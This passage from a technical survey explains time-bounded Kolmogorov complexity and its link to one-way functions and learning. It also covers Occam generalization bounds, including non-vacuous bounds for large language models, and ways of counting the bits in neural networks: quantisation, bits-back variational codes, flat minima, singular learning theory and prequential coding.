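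For the other direction, they built a one-way function from the universal machine. The function takes a number ℓ and a program of ℓ bits, runs the program for t steps, and returns ℓ and the program's output. If we could reverse this function, we could find K^t(x) by asking for an input that produces (1, x), then (2, x), and so on until the first success. This works for most random strings x if failures to reverse the function are rare enough among its outputs. The reason is that every n-bit string has a program of at most n + c bits, where c is a constant. If we choose ℓ at random from 1 to n + c and then a random program of ℓ bits, the pair (K^t(x), x) comes up with probability at least 2^−(n+c) divided by n + c. This is smaller than the probability of x under coin tossing by a factor of at most 2^c × (n + c). So if K^t is mildly hard to compute, the function is at least somewhat hard to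 reverse, and a standard construction that combines many copies of it gives a full one-way function.

The theorem concerns hardness on average, so a proof that K^t is hard to compute for some strings would not yet give one-way functions. Liu, Mazor and Pass (2026), in *Cryptographic Implications of Worst-Case Hardness of Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, study this gap for the approximate problem of distinguishing strings with a short, fast program from strings that have no short program even with polynomially more time. They cite a 2018 theorem by Shuichi Hirahara that, under an assumption about removing randomness from algorithms, if this problem is hard for some strings, it is also hard on average for algorithms that may decline to answer but never answer wrongly. One-way functions require more, namely hardness against algorithms that may also give wrong answers. For NP as a whole,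 whether worst-case hardness implies average-case hardness is a central open question, according to Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*.

One-way functions would also break an identity that holds for K. Without a time limit, the shortest joint description of two strings is as long as a description of one followed by a description of the other given the first, in either order and up to a multiple of log n. Suppose x is a random string and y = f(x), where f is one-way and gives different outputs for different inputs. Describing x first takes about n bits, and describing y then takes almost no more. Describing y first also takes about n bits, but x then needs more than a few multiples of log n additional bits, because otherwise we could reverse f by trying all the programs that short. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues note that the identity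 provably fails for Kt, without any assumption. Under a time limit, a two-part code can therefore be longer than the best joint description of the model and the data.

The same problem can arise with training data. Suppose a million binary labels come from a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to turn each input into a random-looking bit. A model containing the 256-bit key and 10,000 bits of code fits every label, for a total of about 10,256 bits. A fast learner without the key can't predict new labels noticeably better than by tossing a coin, so it can do no better than send the labels as they are, which takes a million bits. The penalised objective therefore has a minimum far below what any fast training method can reach.

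### When an estimate would be enough to learn

If fast estimates of K^t existed, they would give us learning algorithms, although an estimate is only a number and a learner must produce predictions. Suppose a fast program of 10,000 bits computes an unknown function with binary outputs, and we list 20,000 random inputs with their labels. The true labels add only slightly more than 10,000 bits to the complexity of the inputs, because the program generates them all. Labels from coin tosses would add nearly 20,000 bits. An estimator accurate to within a few thousand bits can therefore tell the two lists apart.

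We can turn this test into a predictor by starting with the coin-toss labels and replacing them with true labels one at a time. The estimator classifies the first list as random and the last as compressible, so at some position, switching from a coin toss to the true label must raise the probability of a "compressible" result by at least about 1 in 20,000. To predict the label of a new input, we put the input at that position and guess its label at random. We keep the guess if the result is "compressible" and reverse it otherwise. The probability that the prediction is right then exceeds 1/2 by at least that margin.

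The survey by Goldberg and colleagues cites a theorem for functions with polynomial-size circuits. If fast learners can always do slightly better than chance, on average over how the functions and inputs are generated, then they can also achieve small error. Other methods in the survey build a pseudorandom generator from the unknown function and use a test for compressible strings to reconstruct the function. For data without labels, time-bounded estimates can in some cases replace Solomonoff's incomputable prior in predicting the next part of a sequence. The survey finds that in certain settings, a fast method for either learning or estimation would provide a fast method for the other.

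These results cover very broad classes, such as all functions with polynomial-size circuits, which can't be learned quickly if secure cryptography exists. Narrower classes can be much easier to learn. If a line, or a hyperplane in higher dimensions, separates the examples labeled 1 from those labeled 0, linear programming finds one in polynomial time, with weights that take only polynomially many bits to write down.

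## What does the penalty guarantee, and does a near-minimum still help?

A short description limits how far a model's error on new examples can exceed its error on the training examples. This limit holds for any description we have found, even if a shorter one exists, so it doesn't require computing K(f). A stronger guarantee, that a learner's predictions converge to the true probabilities, depends on how close training comes to the minimum of the penalised objective.

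### The Occam bound

Suppose we choose a classifier before seeing any data and then test it on n independent examples from one source. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the classifier's true error rate exceeds its error rate on those examples by more than ε with probability at most e^(−2nε²). For 100,000 examples and ε = 0.01, this bound is about two in a billion.

Training chooses the classifier after seeing the examples, so the inequality doesn't apply directly. With enough candidates, one of them is likely to fit the sample by luck. We can repair the argument by covering every candidate at once. Before the data arrive, we fix a prefix-free code in which each hypothesis h has a codeword of |h| bits, and we allow h a failure probability of δ × 2^−|h|. By the Kraft inequality, these allowances add up to at most δ. The probability that at least one of several events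 happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). So with probability at least 1 − δ, no hypothesis exceeds its limit. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ × 2^−|h| and solving for ε gives the Occam bound,

test error ≤ training error + √((|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

for all hypotheses at once, including whichever one training selects. Among hypotheses with the same training error, the shortest has the tightest bound, which is a reason to put length in the objective.

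With 100,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the test error of a 1,000-bit hypothesis exceeds its training error by at most 0.059. If it gets 3% of the training examples wrong, then with 95% confidence it gets at most 9% of new ones wrong. At 1,000,000 bits the formula gives 1.86, which is vacuous because no error rate exceeds 1. For two equally common labels, where a coin toss is wrong half the time, the bound becomes useless at about 72,000 bits even if the training error is zero. A lookup table that stores all n labels takes n bits, so its bound on the gap between test and training error stays at about 0.59 however much data we collect.

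The bound is tighter when the hypothesis fits all n training examples. A hypothesis with a true error rate above ε fits them all with probability below e^(−εn), and the same allocation of failure probabilities then limits the test error to (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n. For the 1,000-bit hypothesis, this limit is 0.7%. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) derives bounds of both kinds with a measure of the size of a network's weights in place of |h|.

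A long hypothesis may still predict very well, but the bound gives no information about whether it will. The bound also doesn't guarantee that there is a short hypothesis that fits the training data, and it assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training examples.

### What Kolmogorov complexity adds

The bound holds for any prefix-free code fixed in advance, even a plain numbered list, because the derivation doesn't rely on the code being made of programs. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) consider picking the best of 100 million models by their scores on 20,000 held-out examples. Identifying a model by its number in the list takes about 27 bits. The formula then limits the gap between held-out and true error to 2.4 percentage points with 99% confidence (Goldblum and colleagues give a looser 3.4), so even choosing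 among this many models does little harm.

A code can also consist of ordinary language. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), an AI research agent uses validation data to search for a good model, then must pass on its strategy in a message of limited length. Nothing else it passes on depends on the validation data, so the message's length controls the bound. Fifty tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 take about 850 bits to encode. This is more than necessary, because the encoding treats every string of tokens as equally likely, while the agents write in a dense technical shorthand.

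Kolmogorov complexity removes the need to guess which code will suit the data. For any computable code, some program of a fixed length c decodes its codewords, so K(f) is at most |h| + c for every hypothesis h that computes f. A bound that uses K(f) is therefore at most c bits worse than the bound from the best-suited computable code. In practice, the size of any compressed version of the model can replace K(f) and gives a valid though looser bound.

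### Bounds for large language models

A network with a billion weights takes 16 billion bits at 16 bits per weight, so a useful bound needs heavy compression, a lot of data, or both. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first bounds for language models that were better than random guessing, and extended them to models with over 800 million parameters. It counted each training document as one example, because the tokens within a document depend on one another. The models had to be extremely compressible, so training adjusted only a small set of numbers, and fixed matrices expanded these into changes to the full set of weights. Those numbers and a random seed were enough to reconstruct the model.

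*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text. This follow-up counts tokens instead of documents as data points. Its proof compares the loss on each token with the expected loss given the preceding text. These differences have an expected value of zero even though the tokens are not independent, so an inequality for such sequences replaces Hoeffding's. The proof also needs an upper limit on the loss, which can otherwise be infinite, so the model's predictions include a small share of uniform guessing.

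With 1.2 trillion tokens, much milder compression is enough. LLaMA2-70B has 70 billion weights. At 2 bits each they take 140 billion bits, or about 0.12 bits per token, which makes the square root in the bound about 0.2. The bound multiplies this by the range of the loss, and the result is still better than random guessing. Lotfi and colleagues obtained these bounds for models that people use and that write good text, without changing the models' training.

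The guarantee from Lotfi and colleagues covers less than the Occam bound for independent examples, because it applies only to fresh next tokens after contexts that occurred in training. They argue that the next token is often hard to predict even in a familiar context, so a model can't do well by repeating what it saw. They also estimated the quantity the guarantee bounds for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a correlation of 97.9% with average accuracy on other tasks. When they compressed models more heavily, recall of memorised facts deteriorated faster than recognition of structured patterns, as one would expect if patterns have short descriptions and isolated facts don't.

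Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) tightened the bound in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. When this variation is small, the penalty for length shrinks in proportion to |h|/n instead of its square root. They studied models trained with about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. In their worked example, with 3 bits per weight, the test loss exceeds the training loss by at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). The training loss is around 2 nats, and random guessing would give a loss of about 11. The bound improves with scale because larger models' losses vary less from token to token and rounding their weights reduces accuracy less.

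The newest bounds, from *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026), rely on a code whose length doesn't depend on the number of weights. For models with that ratio of data to size, the code needs only about 1 bit per weight, which would cut the largest term in the 2025 example by about two thirds. For models with a billion parameters, the bounds are tighter than 4-bit rounding could give even if rounding did no damage, and they too improve with scale.

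Bounds from rounding or compression apply to the altered model, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that they may not hold for the original. They also provide little evidence about complexity penalties, since the LLaMA models were trained without one. The bounds do show that very large networks can have descriptions short enough, relative to their data, to rule out severe overfitting.

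### When training stops short of the minimum

An imperfect search weakens the Occam bound only slightly. If the shortest description of a hypothesis takes 1,000 bits and we have found one of 1,100, the limit in the earlier example rises from 0.059 to 0.062. But the bound only compares training error with test error. It doesn't show whether minimising the penalised objective leads to the right predictions. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) study that question in *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, for learners that only come close to the minimum.

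In the setting Jan Poland and Marcus Hutter studied, an unknown computable probability distribution generates an endless sequence of symbols. After each symbol, the learner picks a model for which lambda × K(model) + L(data given model) is nearly as small as possible, and uses it to predict the next symbol. The error at each step is the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over the possible symbols. If the expected total error over all steps is finite, the error at a single step shrinks towards zero. Poland and Hutter proved in 2005 that this total is finite when the learner minimises exactly and lambda = 1.

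Li and colleagues show that it stays finite if the learner is always within a fixed number of bits, C, of the minimum and lambda is at least 1. The total error is then at most

336 × lambda × 2^(C/lambda) × 2^K(μ),

where μ is the true distribution. This can be an enormous number. If μ takes 100 bits to describe, the limit is about 4 × 10^32 even with no slack. Solomonoff's average over all models does far better. It gives every sequence at least 2^−K(μ) times the probability that μ gives it, so its total loss never exceeds that of the true distribution by more than 100 bits.

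Li and colleagues construct a case in which the total error comes within a constant factor of the formula, so the large number is not just a product of loose mathematics. The true sequence is all zeros, and many false models agree with it almost everywhere. Each false model gives some probability to both 0 and 1 at a few steps of its own, and the learner always switches to a model just before it does so. These models are artificial, however, so the example doesn't show that ordinary sets of models behave as badly.

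At lambda = 1, each extra bit of slack doubles the limit, but a stronger penalty weakens this effect. With C = 1,000 bits of slack, the factor lambda × 2^(C/lambda) is about 10^301 at lambda = 1 and about 1,900 at lambda = 700. A penalty that strong also delays the choice of any complex model. In the example with 1,000 labels, the biased coin scored better than the exact rule once lambda passed 4.3.

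Below lambda = 1 the guarantee fails, because memorising the data can add less to the objective than predicting it. With lambda = 0.5 and 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the true model has a very short description and needs one bit to encode each toss, for a total of about 1,000. A model that contains the whole record of tosses takes a little over 1,000 bits to describe, but the objective counts only half of those and the tosses need no further bits, so the total is a little over 500. Such a model can go on to predict the next toss with complete certainty. Its squared error is then 1/2 at every step, and the total error grows without limit. At lambda = 1, moving a bit from the data into the model saves nothing, and marking where the stored record ends takes extra bits, which slowly increase with the record's length and eventually exceed any fixed slack.

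A percentage slack fails at every lambda, because it grows with the data. Suppose the learner may exceed the minimum by 5%. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.6 uses about 1.03 bits per toss of a fair coin, while the true model uses 1. After a million tosses, the wrong model has used about 29,000 extra bits, but the slack is 50,000, so the learner can keep it forever. A fixed slack of 50 bits would exclude it after roughly 1,700 tosses. A percentage slack also soon permits worse models, such as "a fair coin up to now, and only heads from here on", which needs just enough extra bits to state the current position.

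In real training, the excess over the minimum may well be closer to a percentage of the minimum than to a fixed number of bits. If the average loss per example stays slightly above the best achievable value, the total excess grows in proportion to the number of examples. For a language model with a loss of 2 nats per token on a trillion tokens, an excess of 0.1% is about 3 billion bits. No one can confirm that the excess stays within a fixed number of bits, because that would require a kind of lower bound on complexity that no one can obtain.

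The negative results show only that some learner within the permitted slack fails, and others may do well. One of the models that memorise the coin tosses continues with a fair coin after the stored record. Its code length is about the same as that of the overconfident models, and it predicts perfectly. Li and colleagues don't analyse gradient descent or any other search method, so it remains open which kind of near-minimum training tends to find. Their positive theorem covers every method that stays within a fixed slack, provided that the true distribution is among the candidates. But shortening a two-part code need not improve the model's fit at every step, according to a 2009 result by Pieter Adriaans and Paul Vitányi that Li and colleagues cite.

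### Is the reference machine arbitrary?

The Occam bound holds in every programming language that we fix in advance. The bound is useful only for hypotheses with short codewords, and the choice of language determines which hypotheses those are. Musat calls this dependence on language the main limitation of Solomonoff's theory. Every prior corresponds to a code, so any preference among hypotheses is a preference for simplicity in some language.

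Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate the problem with functions from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. We know that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and have to guess f(0). Both f(x) = x and f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with arithmetic modulo 19, fit the three values, but the first gives f(0) = 0 and the second gives f(0) = 9. The second function looks contrived, but a language could have it as a built-in operation and express f(x) = x only as a correction to it.

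Under the invariance theorem, changing the language changes each complexity by at most a constant, but on finite data that constant can matter more than everything else. If a translator between two languages takes 10,000 bits, a hypothesis of 1,000 bits in one may need 11,000 in the other. With 100,000 examples, its Occam limit then rises from 0.059 to 0.195, but with 100 million it rises only from 0.002 to 0.006. Complexity is an exponent in the theorem of Li and colleagues, so the same translator could multiply the limit on total error by 2^10,000.

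A preference for short programs is no better on average than a preference for long ones if all possible labellings are equally likely. David Wolpert proved, in one of the no-free-lunch theorems, that every learner then has the same average accuracy on unseen examples, which is 50% for two labels. Goldblum and colleagues answer that almost all of those labellings are incompressible, whereas the data people want to learn from are compressible. They prove a version of the theorem in which, if the labels are random, then with high probability no classifier that is short relative to the number of examples can have a loss much below that of guessing.

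Their evidence that real data are different comes from compressing them. A file compressor reduced LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech, to 8.36 gigabytes, compared with 9.69 gigabytes when the data were randomly shuffled first. An interpreter for another ordinary language would take up a tiny fraction of that difference, so the objection matters much less for data on this scale. Trained networks also compressed the labels of image collections and of most of the tables that Goldblum and colleagues tried. In one experiment, they rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and gave them to vision networks. The networks performed well even though the inputs had none of the spatial structure they exploit, and a bound on test error calculated from their compressed size came close to the actual error. A shared preference for simple functions would explain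 this better than a design suited to the task.

Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute these findings, but they ask "low complexity relative to what, and why". Arguing that simplicity will work because it has worked before is itself an inference from past to future. They show that the no-free-lunch argument applies to this inference too, because even the complete solutions to many earlier problems would be consistent with every possible solution to the next one. The argument also applies to evolution. In their toy model, a population that starts with all possible functions in equal numbers survives a new test no more often than chance, however many tests came before.

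Their own answer replaces absolute simplicity with accessibility. They give the universal machine a second tape that holds all the information the learner already has, such as a copy of the web, and measure the length of programs that can read it. A short program can then produce the text of *Hamlet* by pointing to a stored copy. A program can also use any programming language with an interpreter on the tape by adding only a pointer, so the original choice of machine matters much less. They prove that, up to a constant that depends on the machine, another predictor can beat Solomonoff's method with this tape only to the extent that the predictor's code contains information about the data that the tape lacks. This guarantees that no predictor available to the learner would have done much better, but not that the predictions are accurate.

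The theorem describes a method that no computer can run. For every computable predictor, there is another, computable in about the same time, that predicts the opposite with high confidence at each step. On some sequences, the second predictor outperforms the first by an unbounded margin. Ebtekar and colleagues leave versions with limited computing time to future work.

Accessibility can still guide the choice of code for a practical penalty. The 15-character rule for the 1,000 labels was short because Alice and Bob already shared a language with a remainder operator. They could also share a software library or a pretrained network, and the penalty would then count only the bits needed to describe what the new model adds. The Occam bound still applies as long as the shared material doesn't depend on the training labels. If it includes them, a few bits can point to a complete lookup table,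 and the bound no longer applies.

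## How can the bits in a neural network be counted?

The simplest way to count the bits is to multiply the number of weights by the number of bits that store each one. This gives an upper bound on K(f), but the bound is often so loose that a penalty based on it would reject every useful network. CIFAR-10, a standard test for image classifiers, has 50,000 training images in ten classes. Listing the labels without a model takes 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,000 bits. A network with a million 32-bit weights takes 32 million bits, about 200 times as many, as Blier and Ollivier note in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018).

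Much of the weight file does not affect the function. The last digits of most weights barely change the outputs. The 1,000 units of a hidden layer can be arranged in 1,000! orders without changing the function, so about 8,500 bits of the file only record their order. The random starting weights also take up space in the file, although a short seed can regenerate them. Qiu and colleagues give the extreme case of a network with billions of weights trained on a few examples. The seed, the training program and those examples are enough to reconstruct it.

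### Rounding, pruning and entropy coding

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values, so a weight with 16 possible values takes 4 bits. Pruning sets the least useful weights to zero, and entropy coding then gives the most common values the shortest codewords. If 90% of the weights are zero after pruning and the rest are spread evenly over the other 15 values, recording whether each weight is zero takes 0.47 bits on average. Recording the values of the nonzero weights adds 0.39 bits, averaged over all weights, for a total of 0.86 bits per weight instead of 4.

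For large language models, the best methods of rounding weights after training use 4 bits per weight or fewer and lose little accuracy. But Qiu and colleagues object that the total number of bits still grows in proportion to the number of weights, however little the model has learned. Coding each weight separately also ignores any relation between weights. In one of Schmidhuber's tasks, the correct weights were the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Coding them one by one takes about 660 bits, while a loop that prints them takes far fewer.

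Rounding is awkward as a training penalty because the number of bits, like the length of a program, changes only in jumps. Hinton and van Camp set rounding aside for this reason in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993). They also showed that weight decay, which is smooth, corresponds to a crude code for the weights. If every weight has the same fixed precision and the code assumes a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around zero, the codeword for a weight w takes a constant number of bits plus a multiple of w². Adding these up over all the weights gives the weight decay penalty plus a constant.

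This code ignores how precisely each weight has to be specified. The weights 0.5 and 0.5038162 get almost the same code length, so even small weights can "smuggle" information through their later digits, as *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) puts it. Writing each weight as a fraction adds bits for those digits, but the code length again changes in jumps.

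### Noisy weights and the bits-back argument

Hinton and van Camp found a smooth penalty that also depends on precision. They replaced each weight with a Gaussian distribution Q, whose mean and standard deviation change during training. A weight that can vary widely without harming the predictions gets a wide distribution and should take few bits to send. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a prior distribution P for the weight.

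When Alice sends a random weight, most of the bits she uses can also carry another message. She uses random bits to draw a precise value w from Q, to within a tiny tolerance t. Sending w with a code based on P takes −log₂ t − log₂ P(w) bits. She then sends the labels, encoded with the network that has these weights. Bob now has all the training data, so he can run the same learning algorithm and work out Q. Knowing Q and w, he can recover the −log₂ t − log₂ Q(w) random bits that Alice used to draw w. If those bits came from another compressed message that Alice wanted to send anyway, she doesn't need to send that message separately. The net number of bits used to send w is the difference, log₂(Q(w)/P(w)), in which t cancels. Its average over Q is the KL divergence KL(Q‖P), a standard measure of how far Q is from P.

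For a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a Q with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the cost in nats is

KL(Q‖P) = −ln σ + (σ² + μ² − 1)/2,

and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. Take a weight with a mean of 0.5 and a tolerance of 2^−20:

| Standard deviation of Q | Bits to send w | Bits recovered | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.5 | 18.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 22.1 | 21.9 | 0.2 |

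A tolerance of 2^−30 would add 10 bits to each of the two middle columns and leave the net number of bits unchanged. If Q equals P, the net is zero, so weights that the data don't constrain add no bits, however many there are. The μ² term is weight decay again, now with an added penalty for precision.

The noise also makes the predictions worse, which limits how wide Q can be. Suppose moving the weight a distance δ from its best value adds aδ²/2 nats to the total loss. Noise with standard deviation σ then adds aσ²/2 on average, and the sum of this added loss and the KL divergence is smallest when σ² = 1/(1 + a). The best standard deviation is 0.1 when a = 99 and 0.9 when a = 0.23. Because a grows in proportion to the number of examples n, σ shrinks like 1/√n, and each weight takes about ½ log₂ n bits plus a constant.

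The complete objective is KL(Q‖P) for all the weights plus the average loss under Q. This is the penalised objective at lambda = 1 with a variational code for the model. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace the coding argument to Chris Wallace's work in 1990. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) notes that the code length is the negative of the evidence lower bound, which variational methods in Bayesian statistics maximise, so any of these methods can train with this penalty. Hinton and van Camp could compute the average loss exactly only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* extended the approach to most networks by estimating the gradients from random samples.

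Blier and Ollivier tested whether the penalty prevents memorisation by training a network with three hidden layers on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, after replacing the labels with random ones. Ordinary training can fit such labels, but with the variational objective, the information in the weights fell to zero and encoding the labels took as many bits as listing them directly. With the true labels, the total code was far shorter than the list, and information in the weights made up about half of it.

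The code usually gives each weight an independent Gaussian, so it misses relations between weights. It also can't spread over the equivalent orderings of the hidden units, so the count still includes the 8,500 bits that record their order. Hinton and van Camp proposed a more flexible prior that mixes several Gaussians, and Shaw and colleagues later used adaptive priors in their variational codes for Transformers.

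Using the code to store a real network is harder, though this doesn't affect a penalty, which needs only the length of the message. *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression* (2017) describes bits-back coding as often impractical and uses coarse rounding instead. *Minimal Random Code Learning* (2018) points out that an earlier compression method inspired by the bits-back argument was not designed to achieve the KL cost, and sets out to achieve it.

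### Flat minima

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, measured precision without choosing a prior. A flat minimum is a large region of weight settings with similarly small error. They drew a box around the current weights within which the network's outputs hardly change. A weight needs fewer digits if its edge of the box is longer. Each doubling of an edge saves one bit, so the description length is minus the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the edges, plus a constant.

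They added an approximation of this sum to the training error and minimised both by gradient descent. This requires second derivatives, but the amount of computation grows with the number of weights at the same rate as in ordinary training. One test used the task from Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld's 1990 paper, in which a straight line separates two classes and some labels are wrong. In ten comparisons from identical starting weights, the ordinary networks kept fitting the wrong labels, while the penalised networks ended up with a single active hidden unit, ignored the irrelevant coordinate and predicted new points better.

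A weakness of the box is that its volume can change when the function doesn't. For example, a hidden unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, as in many modern networks, can have 100 incoming weights and one outgoing weight. Multiplying the incoming weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing one by 10 leaves the function unchanged. But 100 edges of the box become ten times longer and one becomes ten times shorter, which reduces the count by 329 bits. A fixed prior on the weights limits this effect because the larger incoming weights then take more bits to encode.

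### Random subspaces and low-rank updates

The first useful generalisation bounds for language models used a subspace code, in which Alice sends only k trained numbers and a shared random matrix expands them into changes to all the weights. Blier and Ollivier calculated the lengths of such codes from other researchers' experiments. On MNIST, a small convolutional network reached 90% accuracy with 290 trained numbers. At 32 bits each, they take 9,280 bits, about 5% of the length of the label list, not counting the bits needed to correct the network's errors.

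Far fewer numbers can be enough if Bob already has a pretrained model. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) cite a case in which adjusting 200 numbers in a language model with 335 million weights gave 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation, now a common way to fine-tune language models, uses a related code that writes the change to a large matrix as the product of two thin ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 product takes 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as the full matrix.

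Gradient descent can train the k numbers, but whoever sets up the training has to choose k. The code therefore limits the model's size, and trying several values of k turns that limit into a rough penalty. The code misses any simple solution outside the chosen subspace and any pattern among the k numbers.

### When many weight settings compute the same function

The earlier calculation gave about ½ log₂ n bits per weight. For a model with d weights, the total is (d/2) log₂ n, the classical formula that statisticians use to choose between small models. With a trillion examples, it gives about 20 bits per weight, although rounding weights to 4 bits often does little harm. The formula assumes, wrongly for neural networks, that each function corresponds to just one setting of the weights and that the loss rises in every direction around that setting.

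Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces the number of weights, d, with a measure of the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. In the classical case, this volume shrinks in proportion to ε^(d/2) as ε falls. In general, it shrinks roughly like ε^r, where r is the learning coefficient and can be much smaller than d/2.

For example, suppose a model with two weights outputs w₁w₂ times its input, the correct output is always zero, and the excess loss is (w₁w₂)². The excess loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, whatever the value of the other. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, about 0.8% of all settings have an excess loss below one millionth, so picking out this region takes 7 bits. If the excess loss were w₁² + w₂² instead, only settings with both weights near zero would qualify, and picking them out would take 20 bits.

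Urdshals and colleagues turned this into a two-part code. Alice and Bob share a finite list of functions such that every function the network can compute is close to one on the list. Each entry gets a probability equal to the share of weight space that approximately computes it, so functions with many weight settings have short codewords. With a tolerance proportional to 1/n, the message exceeds the shortest possible code for the data by

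r log n − (m − 1) log log n + a constant,

where m is a whole number that also depends on the shape of the region. In the classical case, r = d/2 and m = 1, which gives back the old formula. The theorem assumes independent examples from a distribution that the network can represent exactly, and it describes the limit of large n.

They tested the connection with compression on models of up to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. For each checkpoint, they found the coarsest rounding of the weights that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. To estimate the learning coefficient, they moved the weights randomly around their trained values and measured the average rise in loss. A smaller rise means that more of the nearby settings perform almost as well. Over a large part of training, the precision the models needed rose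 almost linearly with the estimated coefficient, with an R² of 0.98 for the models in the main comparison (1 would be a perfect fit).

The fit leaves out some checkpoints, and both quantities increase during training, so a close correlation is weaker evidence than it would be across unrelated models. Nobody knows the true coefficients of large Transformers, and Urdshals and colleagues say that the estimates depend on the sampling settings and probably differ from the true values. Because every estimate needs a separate sampling run, the coefficient can be measured but is for now impractical as a penalty. It accounts for redundancy in the weights but not for rules that generate them. For example, if a task requires 100 weights with exactly the values 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, each weight counts in full, even though a simple rule generates them all.

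### Coding the labels while learning

A prequential code sends the labels without sending the network's weights. Alice and Bob start with the same inputs, network, random seed and training procedure. Alice encodes the first label using the untrained network's prediction. Once Bob has decoded it, both train on that example and get identical networks. Alice encodes the second label using the new network, and they repeat the process for the remaining labels. The total length is the sum of the losses on each label just before the network trains on it. Retraining after every label would be slow, so in practice they send the labels in blocks and retrain after each block.

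In the example with 1,000 labels from a biased coin, the two-part code took 479 bits, 10 of them for the bias. A prequential code instead estimates the bias as it goes. It sets the probability that the next label is 1 to (number of earlier 1s + 1)/(number of earlier labels + 2). The first label, a 1, takes 1 bit and the second takes 0.58. The tenth label is the first 0 and takes 3.46 bits. All 1,000 labels take 474 bits, 5 fewer than with the two-part code and 5 more than if Bob had known the bias from the start.

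Blier and Ollivier compared the codes on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For the variational and prequential codes, they chose the networks that compressed best. The figures for the codes that send weights or subspace coordinates come from other researchers' networks and leave out the bits for the labels, so they are lower limits on the total code length.

| Code | MNIST, thousands of bits | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10, thousands of bits | Test accuracy |
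|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of labels, no model | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Weights at 32 bits | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Compressed weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Random subspace | over 9.3 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The prequential code was about a fifth as long as the variational code on MNIST and half as long on CIFAR-10, even though variational training directly minimises its own code length. (The paper's text gives slightly worse variational results than its table, such as 24,100 bits on MNIST.) Under the classical assumptions, two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all approach the same length, so there was no theoretical reason to expect such a gap. Blier and Ollivier suggest that the optimisation may have been poor, or that independent Gaussians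 may fit the true distribution over weights badly. They doubt that the prior caused the gap, because changing it made little difference. These 2018 results are from small image tasks, but they show that a code gradient descent can minimise may still give a much longer description than one it can't minimise.

The prequential code is inefficient at the start of training, when a large network can overfit the first few examples and predict the next ones worse than chance. On CIFAR-10, the best network predicted new labels better than chance after 1,000 examples, but its total message became shorter than the plain list of labels only after 5,000. Switching between several models during the message reduces this inefficiency.

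A prequential length summarises an entire training run, so it can't easily be a term in the loss that the same run minimises. It can help researchers choose between architectures or training procedures after the runs have finished.

### Separating the model from the data

The prequential message contains both the labels and the trained network. Subtracting the number of bits the labels would take if Bob already had the final network leaves the network's share, called the regret. For the biased coin, the regret is 474 − 469, or about 5 bits, close to the ½ log₂ 1,000 that the classical formula gives for one parameter. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes a model's length in the same way, as the area between the learning curve and its final level.

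This subtraction isn't a code, because no message of that length lets Bob reconstruct just the network. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under one condition, the average regret is still an upper bound on an average description length. Suppose training is deterministic, and let T(w) be the probability that it ends at the weights w when the inputs are fixed and the labels come from their true distribution P. A code based on T describes w in −log₂ T(w) bits. The condition is that the trained network gives the training labels a probability of at least P(labels)/T(w). Taking negative logarithms shows that the labels take at most −log₂ P(labels) + log₂ T(w) bits under the final network. No prequential code can use fewer than −log₂ P(labels) bits on average. Subtracting the first bound from the second shows that the average regret is at least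 the average of −log₂ T(w).

The condition is plausible if many sets of labels lead to the same weights, but nobody can check it directly. If every set of labels leads to different weights, the condition requires a training loss of exactly zero. Full-precision weights may come close to this case, since changing one label usually changes some of their digits. The code based on T is also specific to one training procedure, and no one can calculate its codewords for a real network.

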